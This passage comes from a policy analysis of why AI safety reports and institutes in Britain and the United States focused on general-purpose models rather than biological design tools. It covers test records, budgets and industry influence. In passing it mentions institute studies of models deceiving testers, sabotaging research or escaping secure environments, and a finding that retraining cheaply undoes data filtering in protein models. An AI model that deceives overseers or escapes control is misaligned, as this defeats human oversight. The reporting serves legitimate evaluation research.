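But the claim that progress had been *most* rapid there calls for a comparison, which the scope statements of 2024 and 2025 don't provide. In both editions, the only reference in the relevant paragraph supports a remark about military AI. Elsewhere, the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* stated that "advances in biological design are occurring rapidly", and that this made future capabilities and risks markedly uncertain. It reported that EVEscape had predicted 66% of the coronavirus variants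 that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models.

A better forecast of viral evolution and a better score in mathematics can't be compared on a common scale. The strongest results in biology also tend to come from foundation models, which the Report already counts as general-purpose, so they are weaker evidence about the tools it excludes. The claim is plausible for AI as a whole but unproven for specialised biological tools. Even if it is true, it only justifies giving general-purpose AI more space.

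The claim that the risks of general-purpose AI are less studied is largely right when the comparison is with everyday narrow AI. Researchers had been investigating biased hiring software and facial recognition for years before ChatGPT. The interim report's section on bias draws on studies of narrow AI because of what it calls a "rich history of research" there.

Less was known, however, about the risks of specialised biological tools than about those of chatbots, so if the International AI Safety Report had chosen its subject by how little was known about the risks, it would have had more reason to cover the tools. By January 2025, researchers had tested language models on laboratory planning and error-spotting, and had compared their help with what people could find on the internet. The report published that month described attempts to limit the misuse of models trained on biological data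 as "rare and underdeveloped" compared with those for language models. The edition published a year later cited a survey that found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 biological tools.

The reasons given in 2026 have the same weakness. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says it focuses on emerging risks because policymakers' difficulties are greatest "where scientific understanding is thinnest", but that description also fits specialised biological tools fairly well.

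One reasonable explanation for the focus on general-purpose AI is that Bengio's team could only summarise research that already existed. The interim report did not assess chemical, radiological and nuclear misuse because there was too little scientific work on it. A suitable subject may need enough research to review while its main questions are still open, and general-purpose AI may have been one of the few that qualified in 2024. But the writers never made this argument about narrow AI, and it was somewhat less convincing by 2026, when they found enough material on biological tools to fill several pages.

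The report's third reason for its scope follows a list of examples: biased hiring decisions, car crashes, harmful medical recommendations and autonomous weapons. The 2024 and 2025 editions both say that such topics "are covered in other fora". It isn't clear whether "such topics" means the whole list or only the weapons, but the statement is fair either way. Most countries have authorities responsible for employment, road safety and medicine, and governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years.

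Hazardous biological tools are not on the list, and the reason for the list is hard to extend to them. The nearest thing they have to a forum is the pair of treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. The January 2025 Report notes that countries that have joined must prevent the development and use of such weapons. The treaties do not, however, provide for anyone to assess software that might help to make them. The Report treats the treaties mostly as an obstacle to research, warning that treaty commitments may constrain direct studies of whether a tool could contribute to a toxin weapon, because the experiment might itself come too close to weapons development. The treaties may therefore make the risk harder to measure.

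The 2026 International AI Safety Report names one body it is meant to complement, the UN's new scientific panel on AI, rather than referring to other fora in general as before. It connects the panel with human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Like the earlier list, these are the broader social concerns that the Bletchley signatories had kept separate from frontier AI, and they do not include biological tools.

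## What the safety institutes tested and what their resources allowed

The International AI Safety Report could only summarise existing research, whereas the safety institutes could run their own tests, so their choice of models shows more directly what governments thought worth examining. In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) explained how it would choose which models to test.

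### How the UK institute chose its models

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) defines advanced AI to include general-purpose systems and "highly capable narrow AI models that could cause harm in specific domains". This definition is close to the wider sense of "frontier" in the Bletchley Declaration, and it clearly covers a dangerous biological tool. The British institute, at least, began with specialised tools in its scope.

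Narrow AI models were much less likely to be chosen for testing. AISI wrote that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every model that developers released, so it would pick those most likely to have harmful capabilities, judging by "inputs such as compute used for training, as well as expected accessibility". It treated these as rough proxies for risk and hoped to develop better ones.

Selecting models by training compute favours language models, because companies use far more compute to train them than other models. By a standard estimate, the largest protein model that the institute trained for its own research in 2026 took about 6 × 10²¹ operations to train, less than a tenth of the European Commission's rough threshold for general-purpose AI.

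Accessibility, unlike compute, might have been a reason to test biological tools, since many are free to download and AISI said it would consider openly released systems. But accessibility can also mean how many people are able to use a system. Far more people can use a chatbot than a protein-design program, which is of little use without training in biology. AISI did not explain which meaning it intended, or how it weighed accessibility against compute.

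The institute's methods also suited language models. The four it listed were sets of questions, probing by experts, experiments that compare AI help with existing tools such as internet search, and tests of AI agents that plan and use software. All four work best on a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, and protein models typically don't. Researchers could still adapt the comparison experiment by giving a biological tool to one group of scientists and withholding it from another.

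In April 2024, the institute released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, as a framework for evaluating large language models. Inspect reduced the work needed for each further test of a chatbot, but it was much less useful for testing protein models.

The institute's approach to misuse also favoured general-purpose models. AISI wanted to know whether AI lowers the barriers for people who intend harm, and its early studies mostly concerned novices. It reported that language models could coach a beginner through a problem in a way that a web search could not, although they were often wrong. It also gave models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The usual worry about specialised tools is that they will extend what a trained scientist can do, which a programme that looks for help to novices would probably miss.

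AISI described its work as evaluating systems "developed by companies" and linked its first milestone to the testing plan that governments and ten companies had agreed at Bletchley. Universities and non-profit institutes, which develop many biological tools, were not part of that plan.

By October 2024, the focus on general-purpose AI was explicit. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said the institute had spent its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general-purpose capability. AISI used compute to identify these systems, conceded that this "could miss other systems that may pose risk", and again promised a better method. Its account of which systems to test did not include narrow models, which had been part of the February definition.

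AISI listed changes that might justify testing a model again after its release, including new connections to other software and extra training for a specific field. Like the Seoul commitments, this list could cover a biological tool only when it is attached to a chatbot.

These two papers are the best direct evidence for the limited-capacity explanation, because the institute gave capacity as its reason for being selective. It never argued that narrow models were less dangerous. It may never have decided to exclude them, since a convenient measure like compute can leave out a whole class of models that no one considered.

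### The published tests

The table lists the main tests that the British and American institutes and their international network published between February 2024 and October 2026. Most of the British entries come from the list of posts on AISI's website, and the American ones from evaluation reports by CAISI, the renamed US institute.

| Published | Institute | System | Type | What the test examined |
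|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | UK | Several models | Language | Cyberattacks, microbiology, safeguards, biased advice |
| Feb 2024 | UK | Several image generators | Image | Social stereotypes |
| May 2024 | UK | Leading models | Language | Cyber, chemistry, biology, agents, safeguards |
| Nov 2024 | UK and US | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Language | Biology and other capabilities |
| Dec 2024 | UK and US | OpenAI o1 | Language | Capabilities before release |
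| 2025 | US | DeepSeek models | Language | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, censorship |
| Jul 2025 | International network | AI agents | Language | Data leaks, fraud, cyber |
| Aug 2025 | UK with Oxford and EleutherAI | Models trained for the study | Language | Whether a safeguard lasts |
| Nov 2025 | UK | Three Claude models | Language | Misaligned behaviour |
| Dec 2025 | UK | Two years of tests (Frontier AI Trends Report) | Language | Biology, chemistry, cyber, autonomy, persuasion |
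| Dec 2025 | US | Kimi K2 Thinking | Language | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, censorship |
| Spring 2026 | UK | Claude Mythos Preview | Language | Cyber |
| Spring 2026 | UK | GPT-5.5 | Language | Cyber |
| May 2026 | US | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Language | Cyber, software, science, reasoning, mathematics |
| Jul 2026 | UK and US | Kimi K3 | Language | Cyber |
| Sep 2026 | UK | GPT-6 Astra | Language | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |
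| Oct 2026 | UK with SecureBio | Coding agents | Language | Ability to rebuild biological tools |
| Oct 2026 | UK with Oxford and others | Protein models trained for the study | Specialised tool | Whether a safeguard lasts |

Sixteen of the 18 entries concern language models or agents that run on them. One concerns image generators, and the last concerns a specialised tool. The UK institute's many smaller studies, on subjects such as sycophancy, self-replication and election information, were also about language models. Of the nearly 100 posts on its website up to late October 2026, only two mention biological tools in their titles or summaries, both from that month.

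The early study of image generators was a modest exception. AISI repeated an experiment by other researchers, running the same prompts on newer models and taking the first 12 images from each. The newer models produced better images, but the stereotypes remained. Image generators don't count as specialised tools here because the study concerned bias rather than, say, weapons. Still, a team of about two dozen researchers could test something other than a chatbot when a method already existed and the models took written prompts.

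Nearly all the biology entries in the right-hand column are tests of language models on biology tasks, rather than tests of biological tools. For example, part of the two institutes' joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet measured how well Anthropic's chatbot could do such tasks.

The same is true of the Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK institute's summary of two years of testing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that novices could complete difficult laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed. These findings are serious and partly justify the attention to chatbots. They also show that by the end of 2025 the institute could arrange experiments in a real laboratory. The need for laboratory work is one reason biological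 tools are hard to evaluate, so the institute was better placed to try evaluating them than it had been in 2024.

CAISI's public evaluations had less to do with biological risk. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five subjects and concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. The closest it came to testing biology was two sets of advanced science questions. CAISI also measured how often some Chinese models repeated their government's talking points. These tests help assess competition between countries, and testing a protein model would be of little use for that.

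### The two studies of October 2026

On 26 October 2026, the UK institute published two studies of biological tools, only one of which tested such tools for a safety problem. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes, left information about viruses out of the training data for some of them, and compared the results. Such filtering is the usual safeguard for biological foundation models that anyone can download.

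Filtering the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at other tasks, and the effect was greater in larger models. However, further training on the missing data restored the lost performance and took few resources. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering is moderately effective but can be undone by someone with modest resources and the relevant data.

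This study tested specialised tools rather than assessing their risks from documents, but it was limited. The researchers built their own models to an existing design and studied how well a safeguard held. They didn't examine whether any tool already in use could help someone cause serious harm, as the institutes usually do with a new chatbot.

The institute had also studied this safeguard in language models before studying it in protein models. The University of Oxford (2025) announced the earlier study, conducted jointly with EleutherAI and the institute, in August 2025. Maiwald and colleagues wrote that most previous work had been on general-purpose models, and that specialised ones "remain understudied". One would expect this order if researchers develop a method on chatbots and then apply it to specialised models.

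The companion study, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language-model coding agents could rebuild published biological tools. The agents had training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either a summary or the full text of the original paper, but no internet access. The best agent matched or beat the original's score on selected functions of two simpler tools. No agent convincingly rebuilt the most complex tool, and one submitted what amounted to a lookup table of known structures.

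This matters for policy because withholding a risky tool does less to prevent misuse if an agent can rebuild it from a description. The table counts the tested systems as language models because that is what they were. The researchers also scored existing biological tools on the same measures, as a comparison for the copies, but those scores show how well the tools work, not how dangerous they are.

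### What the institutes kept private

The institutes have done more testing than they have published. AISI said in 2024 that it would keep its detailed methods confidential and publish only "a select portion" of its results, leaving out sensitive and national-security information. In May 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The table contains only five evaluations that involved the American institute by that date.

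The American record, already thin, became thinner in June 2026, when White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while it continued testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in Hindustan Times. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute came out the next month, so either officials made an exception or the halt had ended by then.

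Biological work is among the most likely to stay secret, because a detailed account of what a tool can do might help someone misuse it. An institute could have tested a dozen biological tools and published nothing. Training protein models of several sizes also takes time, so the UK institute must have started work on the subject some time before October 2026.

Secrecy does not fully explain this, however. Results about chatbots and biology are sensitive too, but the UK institute published them in general terms from 2024 onward. It could have done the same for specialised tools, or at least said that it was testing them.

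Outside experts don't seem to have thought that CAISI was doing enough of this work either. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommended that CAISI lead tests of the most advanced biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from other agencies and the international network. This recommendation would be a little odd if a substantial programme already existed, although CSIS may not have known about classified work.

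The UK institute also pays for outside research. In 2024, it offered grants of up to £200,000 for "systemic AI safety", and in February 2026 it announced 60 awards for alignment research, drawn from £27 million in funding. Neither scheme was mainly about biological tools, though individual grants might have covered them. A bounty in November 2024 paid for new tests of dangerous capabilities, specifically in frontier AI systems.

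### New names and missions

The UK institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Since then, none of the titles or summaries on its list of posts has mentioned bias, while crime, cyberattacks and misbehaving agents have appeared often. The institute therefore seems to have given up the line of work that included the study of image generators. The turn towards security should have encouraged work on specialised tools, since weapons are a security problem in a way that stereotypes mostly are not, but any such effect took 20 months to appear.

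In the United States, President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its May 2026 release, NIST described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing "commercial AI systems". The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that the administration's plan also called for CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier systems for national-security risks, together with their developers and with agencies that understand biology. Biological risk therefore stayed on CAISI's agenda, but a free tool from a university laboratory is neither commercial nor, in the usual sense, frontier AI.

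By February 2026, the international network of AI safety institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have mostly worked on how to test well. In July 2025, they published a joint exercise on AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. They published a list of good practices and open questions in early 2026 and met again in Seoul that July.

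The joint exercise tested agents, which many of the members were already testing on their own. The new name does not rule out work on specialised tools, though, and a body for the science of measurement might be a natural place to work out how to evaluate them, because its members could share the cost.

By November 2026, CAISI's name had changed again. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide from "CAISSI". The "SI" in the title probably stands for superintelligence, which NIST now lists among its subjects. "Uplift" means how much AI helps someone do a task. A good standard for measuring uplift could also be useful for biological tools, but the title suggests that the guide is meant for the most general systems.

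### Money, staff and access

Britain's AISI had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by May, and it has grown a great deal since. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI's funding in 2026 was almost six times CAISI's, and its staff was more than three times as large. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, which implies that AISI had somewhat under $90 million.

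CAISI had $10 million from Congress and $5 million on loan from a government technology fund, which was half of a two-year, $10 million advance. One draft bill would have authorised $100 million for CAISI, but a rule on spending limits kept the measure that reached a committee to $20 million. A legal researcher told Transformer that with $20 million, CAISI could do what it already does "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

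Staffing at CAISI has been unsettled too. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment at OpenAI. Biology specialists seem easier to lose. Steph Guerra, a biologist now at the research organisation RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she built up the government's capacity to evaluate AI for national-security weaknesses while she was at NIST. Her departure alone doesn't prove a shortage, but it may matter in a small office.

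The institutes also depend on companies to voluntarily give them early access to models. AISI reported that it had begun testing models before release by February 2024 and had completed several such tests by October. It has since described collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. CAISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dating back to the Biden administration, and in May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House soon had that announcement taken down.

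These agreements give the institutes access they couldn't get otherwise. NIST says that developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that the safeguards would hide. The agreements also bring deadlines, because a company with a release date wants results within weeks. AISI called it a "key challenge" to do rigorous work that fast. There is no such deadline for testing a protein model that has been online for two years.

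Access probably helps explain why institutes tested general-purpose models first. It doesn't explain why they took so long to test specialised tools, since many of these are open to anyone and an institute can test them with little help from the developer. CAISI, for example, ran the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented computers without, as far as its report shows, any help from the Chinese developer. It could have done the same with an open biological tool, and most such tools are far smaller.

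### Growth and scope

The UK institute has several times CAISI's budget and produced both of the 2026 studies on biological tools. CAISI has published nothing comparable. The richer institute seems to have covered more, as expected if limited capacity was the obstacle. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only two institutes to compare and much of their work is secret.

Limited resources explain less well what the institutes did as they grew, because their scope should also have widened. For more than two years, most of the UK institute's visible growth went into studying language models in greater depth. In its early cyber work, experts broke an attack into separate tasks and judged how well a model did each one. By July 2026, it was testing models on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, using a simulated company network of about 20 machines.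 In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

The institute's biology testing also moved from 101 questions about microbiology to laboratory experiments. The institute also started or expanded work on whether models deceive their testers, sabotage research, escape from secure environments or change people's political views. All of this work is valuable, but very little of it concerns systems other than language models.

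A defender of the capacity explanation could reply that the workload grew as fast as the budget, so the institute never had anything to spare. Companies released more models, and each took longer to test. AISI found that an agent may do much better when testers allow it more computing power, so a test that uses little can underestimate it. The reply may well be right, but then the budget alone doesn't determine whether biological tools get tested. If testing chatbots can use up any amount of money, someone has to decide that biological tools matter enough to displace something else.

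The 2026 studies also give some idea of what such work costs. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues used, training their largest protein model once would cost about $20,000 in computer time. In the other study, each attempt to rebuild a tool cost between $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool. These are small sums for an institute with tens of millions of pounds a year. Studies that need a laboratory would cost more, but the institute was already paying for some of those.

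The institute was probably shorter of staff than of money. Seven of the protein study's 12 authors worked there, as did seven of the companion study's 11. Two worked on both, so the studies involved 12 staff, about half as many as the institute's research team had in February 2024. Even with these 12, the institute relied on partners at Oxford, the Broad Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Not all of them will have worked on the studies full-time, but in early 2024, with two dozen researchers and a queue of new chatbots to test, the institute could hardly have spared so many. Limited capacity is therefore a good explanation for 2024, but a weaker one for each year after.

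Other parts of government also have expertise in biological data. Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, reported in July that NIST would begin a new testing programme with models for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme is meant to compare the models' performance, not the harm they could do, but it suggests that NIST, the agency CAISI belongs to, believes it can test specialised models.

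By late October 2026, the British government had announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, more than the institute's whole yearly budget, but testing biological tools is not among the lab's first tasks. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes the lab as part of a £165 million national initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, much of it as credits for using their models. According to the announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will start by using frontier AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Its broader mission to understand biological threats leaves room for testing biological tools. Basecamp Research, a British company, will give the lab access to its own biological models, so the lab's scientists may well use specialised tools before they are asked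 to test any.

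## Evidence of industry influence on the scope

The credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain's biosecurity lab give its scientists a reason to start with those companies' models. The argument that industry shaped the whole international effort uses the same reasoning. A few companies supplied the term "frontier AI", the format of voluntary promises, much of the expertise and early access to the models. Public bodies then studied those companies' products. On this view, nobody had to argue that biological tools were safe, because officials had adopted a vocabulary and working habits that largely left them out.

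Much of that description is accurate, but it is harder to show that company influence caused the narrowing. Officials who chose to focus on general-purpose AI for their own reasons would also have turned to the companies that build it.

### How the term reached government

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, a British researcher on responsible AI, complained that the government had let the industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI", though it probably hadn't. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept*, searched news and academic databases and found the phrase in Chinese news reports from 2018 and in papers by Chinese researchers from 2019, where it meant advanced research in general and didn't particularly suggest danger.

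The sense of "frontier AI" that governments adopted dates from July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined it as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Seven of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, and an eighth was an OpenAI contractor at the time. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Most of the other authors came from universities and research organisations, so both company staff and independent researchers shaped the definition.

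Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left out narrow models, "even when these models could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities". They reasoned that more targeted regulation would suit such models better, because someone who builds a model to find more toxic compounds or more virulent pathogens intends the harm or can at least foresee it. They added in a footnote that existing laws should already cover the deliberate creation of dangerous narrow models, and that if they did not, changing them would be "appropriate and urgent".

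This is a principled reason, which the Seoul commitments lack. It works for a model that someone builds to do harm, but much less well for one that a university trains for vaccine research and a stranger later misuses. Some of the paper's own examples are also hard to reconcile with the exclusion. Its first evidence that dangerous chemical capabilities were starting to emerge was an experiment with a narrow drug-discovery program. It also used AlphaFold 2 to illustrate how quickly AI capabilities spread, because other researchers had openly released a similar model within about two years. Rapid spread was one of the three problems that, according to the paper, made frontier models different from most other AI.

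The paper supported special rules for frontier models and targeted laws for dangerous narrow models. At Seoul, the companies and governments took up a version of the frontier rules but did nothing about the laws for narrow models.

The wording then reached the British government by what look like two routes.

| 2023 | Who used the wording | How they described the models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation | "could have dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety" |
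| 26 July | Frontier Model Forum, founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" |
| September | UK government, for its Frontier AI Taskforce | The same words as the Centre's |
| 25 September | UK government, for the Bletchley summit | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |

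The taskforce was a government research team that later became the AI Safety Institute. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, and ministers told the UK Parliament that they had renamed it on 7 September to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats* (O'Callaghan, 2023) reported the government's explanation of the new name, which repeated the Centre's sentence from July. Three people wrote that sentence for the July paper, and none of them was employed by an AI company.

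For the summit, the government switched to a definition much closer to the Forum's. It said it had built on definitions from civil society and companies, though the similar wording doesn't prove copying. The Seoul drafters seem to have reused the British text, so a phrase resembling one that four companies published in July 2023 probably set the scope of the commitments those companies made in May 2024.

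The switch also changed the definition's criterion from danger to comparison with the most advanced models. Officials could have extended the taskforce's version fairly easily to cover a hazardous biological tool, but the summit's version is harder to extend that way. In October, the UK government added in a discussion paper that frontier AI was for now mainly large language models, although it might later be based on a different technology.

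The use of training compute to define frontier models may also have entered policy through industry-linked research. "Frontier AI Regulation" (Anderljung et al., 2023) suggested a very high level of compute as an initial way to identify these models, and mentioned 10²⁶ operations, perhaps more than any developer had used by then. The UK institute later selected models partly by compute, and California put the 10²⁶ figure into law. The paper had warned that good data and better algorithms can also produce leading models, and that the definition would need refining.

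Critics of the word "frontier" have mostly had concerns other than biological tools. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor because Americans have long used the idea of open territory to justify land grabs and exploitation, and the word might excuse similar conduct. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, addresses scope more directly. It describes "frontier AI" as useful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that AI governance should not deal only with those models.

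### Who signed and who attended

Nine of the 16 original signatories at Seoul were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics signed from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The other three were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined in February 2025. MLex (2025) describes NVIDIA as mainly a chip designer, Magic as a Californian company trying to build artificial general intelligence by automating research and coding, and MiniMax and 01.ai as Chinese developers of language models.

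No university or non-profit developer of biological tools is on the list. The closest to a public research body is the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which is there as the developer of the Falcon language models. The governments had been looking for companies, so the absence of universities is not surprising.

Among the signatories, the missing clause matters most for Google and NVIDIA. Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold, and NVIDIA offers biology models through its BioNeMo platform. Under the Seoul definition, both companies can treat such models as outside their promises. That gives them a possible motive, but NVIDIA signed almost nine months after the text was final, so its signature is not evidence about the drafting. Most of the other signatories are known for language models, and keeping the clause would have affected them little or not at all.

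Industry was well represented at Bletchley too. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), the guest list included 40 industry and related organisations, of which half had headquarters in the United States and 34 were technology companies. But the UK government also invited some of the industry's sharper critics, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, attended both Bletchley and Seoul, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

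Attendance at the summit is a weak measure of influence because much of the agenda was fixed before anyone arrived. In early September 2023, the British prime minister's representatives began discussions with other countries and "a number of leading frontier AI organisations", in the UK government's words. The technology secretary also met civil society groups, and the government arranged four official events with partners before the summit. One of these, at the Royal Society, was about AI risks across the scientific disciplines, so biologists had at least one obvious place to raise their concerns.

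Companies also published safety policies before governments adopted the format. Six companies released theirs in the week before Bletchley. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, called this a good step, but found that the policies lacked important details and asked for oversight by academics, civil society and governments. At Seoul half a year later, governments accepted published company frameworks as the main instrument. The format has since spread, and Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, sees the Seoul text reflected in China's AI Safety Commitments.

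### What studies of influence have measured

The most relevant study of how AI companies influence policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, a few months before the Seoul summit. Two were current or former staff of the US Congress, five were academics and researchers, and ten worked at think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. The researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

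Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. The researchers used the term to mean steering the conversation towards or away from particular problems, or setting the default standards and measurements. Interviewees mentioned direct advocacy (such as lobbying and private meetings) in 13 interviews, influence through academics in ten, and selective release of information in nine. The published version of the study, by Wei and colleagues, adds influence through the media and deference to people of high status, which each came up in seven interviews.

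The popularity of agenda-setting among interviewees fits the claim about scope fairly well, since an agenda-setter would want to supply a shared term for the problem. But the interviewees were reporting impressions, and a printed list can make everything on it seem plausible. Most also did not think companies had already captured American policy. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only when it leads to an outcome against the public interest, which is a higher bar than influence alone.

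A more basic limitation of the study is that the interviewer told participants to think about general-purpose systems "rather than narrow or domain-specific AI systems", so they had little reason to say whether companies had drawn attention away from biological tools. The researchers were investigating industry influence, yet they also adopted this scope, which suggests that it had come to seem natural by early 2024, even to people with no wish to please the companies.

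Figures on lobbying are easier to check, but they are just as general. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry organisations had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, when the number of such lobbyists rose by 120%. They also cite a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. These figures show who had officials' attention but not what anyone asked for, and they do not separate lobbying on copyright from lobbying on the definition of frontier AI.

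*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a later study, used news coverage instead of interviews. It lists 27 ways in which companies and governments can bend regulation towards private interests, and reports 249 instances, marked by hand in 100 news articles. The two most frequent kinds were shaping public debate and research, and breaking or stretching existing laws such as those on copyright and privacy. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture there is. A count of news stories couldn't measure this, because it also depends on what journalists choose to cover.

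Birhane and colleagues most often found companies and politicians claiming that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest requires lighter regulation. These are arguments for less regulation of AI in general, and they give no particular reason to regulate chatbots but not protein models.

### Would the companies have wanted this scope?

A general-purpose scope puts the burden on the very companies that supposedly arranged it. Anderljung and colleagues, including their co-authors from companies, wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and discussed giving governments the power to license frontier models. Both points count against the idea that companies sought this scope to escape scrutiny.

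The usual argument, that large companies can profit from being regulated, may explain why some companies supported frontier rules, but it doesn't explain why those rules left out biological tools. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, explains that established firms can gain market share from rules that raise their rivals' costs. A university laboratory with a protein model isn't a rival to ChatGPT, however. The rivals that companies would want to burden are other developers of language models, and a general-purpose scope can cover them. Only three of the interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

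Where researchers have found lobbying over scope, companies were trying to limit coverage of general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues report that industry fought to keep these models out of the EU's AI Act. Interviewees described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Companies also had an interest in moving duties from those who build general-purpose models to those who use them in products. A company that wanted attention on narrow uses of AI in 2023 would have been unlikely to ask for a general-purpose scope a few months later.

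Companies may have accepted a general-purpose scope at Seoul and opposed it in Brussels if they treated voluntary and binding measures differently. Wei and colleagues note that many firms support regulation in public and are much less supportive in private. A promise that no one can enforce constrains a company little and makes it look responsible. Even then, the companies would only have been content with the scope at Seoul, without needing to ask for it.

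Another reply is that the developers who benefited from the omission are unlikely to have negotiated it, because universities and small non-profit institutes didn't have dozens of lobbyists working on AI. This seems right, but drug companies also develop and use biological tools, and they have long experience of lobbying. Wei and colleagues sorted industry into eight categories, including cloud companies, chip makers and venture capital, but did not separate out drug or biotechnology firms. It is unclear whether such firms ever took an interest in the definition of frontier AI.

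Governments also had their own security reasons. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the taskforce's first progress report, warned about AI that could write software or model biology well enough to increase the threat of attacks. It called for neutral testing so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". According to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the taskforce's advisers included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. The government also took precautions over the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. When he was appointed, the UK government (2023) said he had agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models.

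These facts make it implausible that British officials cared about AI risk only because companies told them to. They do less to explain why the scope narrowed. An AI system "more capable at modelling biology", in the taskforce's phrase, could be a protein model as easily as a chatbot. Officials seriously interested in biological attacks had good reason to keep considering specialised tools, and the companies' interests wouldn't have stopped them.

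### Lobbying and availability

Industry can influence the scope of AI safety efforts in two ways, which leave different evidence. One is lobbying, in which a company asks officials for something and they grant it. There should then be a meeting, a letter or a marked-up draft, and someone who remembers the request. The other is influence by availability, which can happen without anyone requesting or intending it. Officials study the models they can get, using existing methods and advice from the people who know most about the subject.

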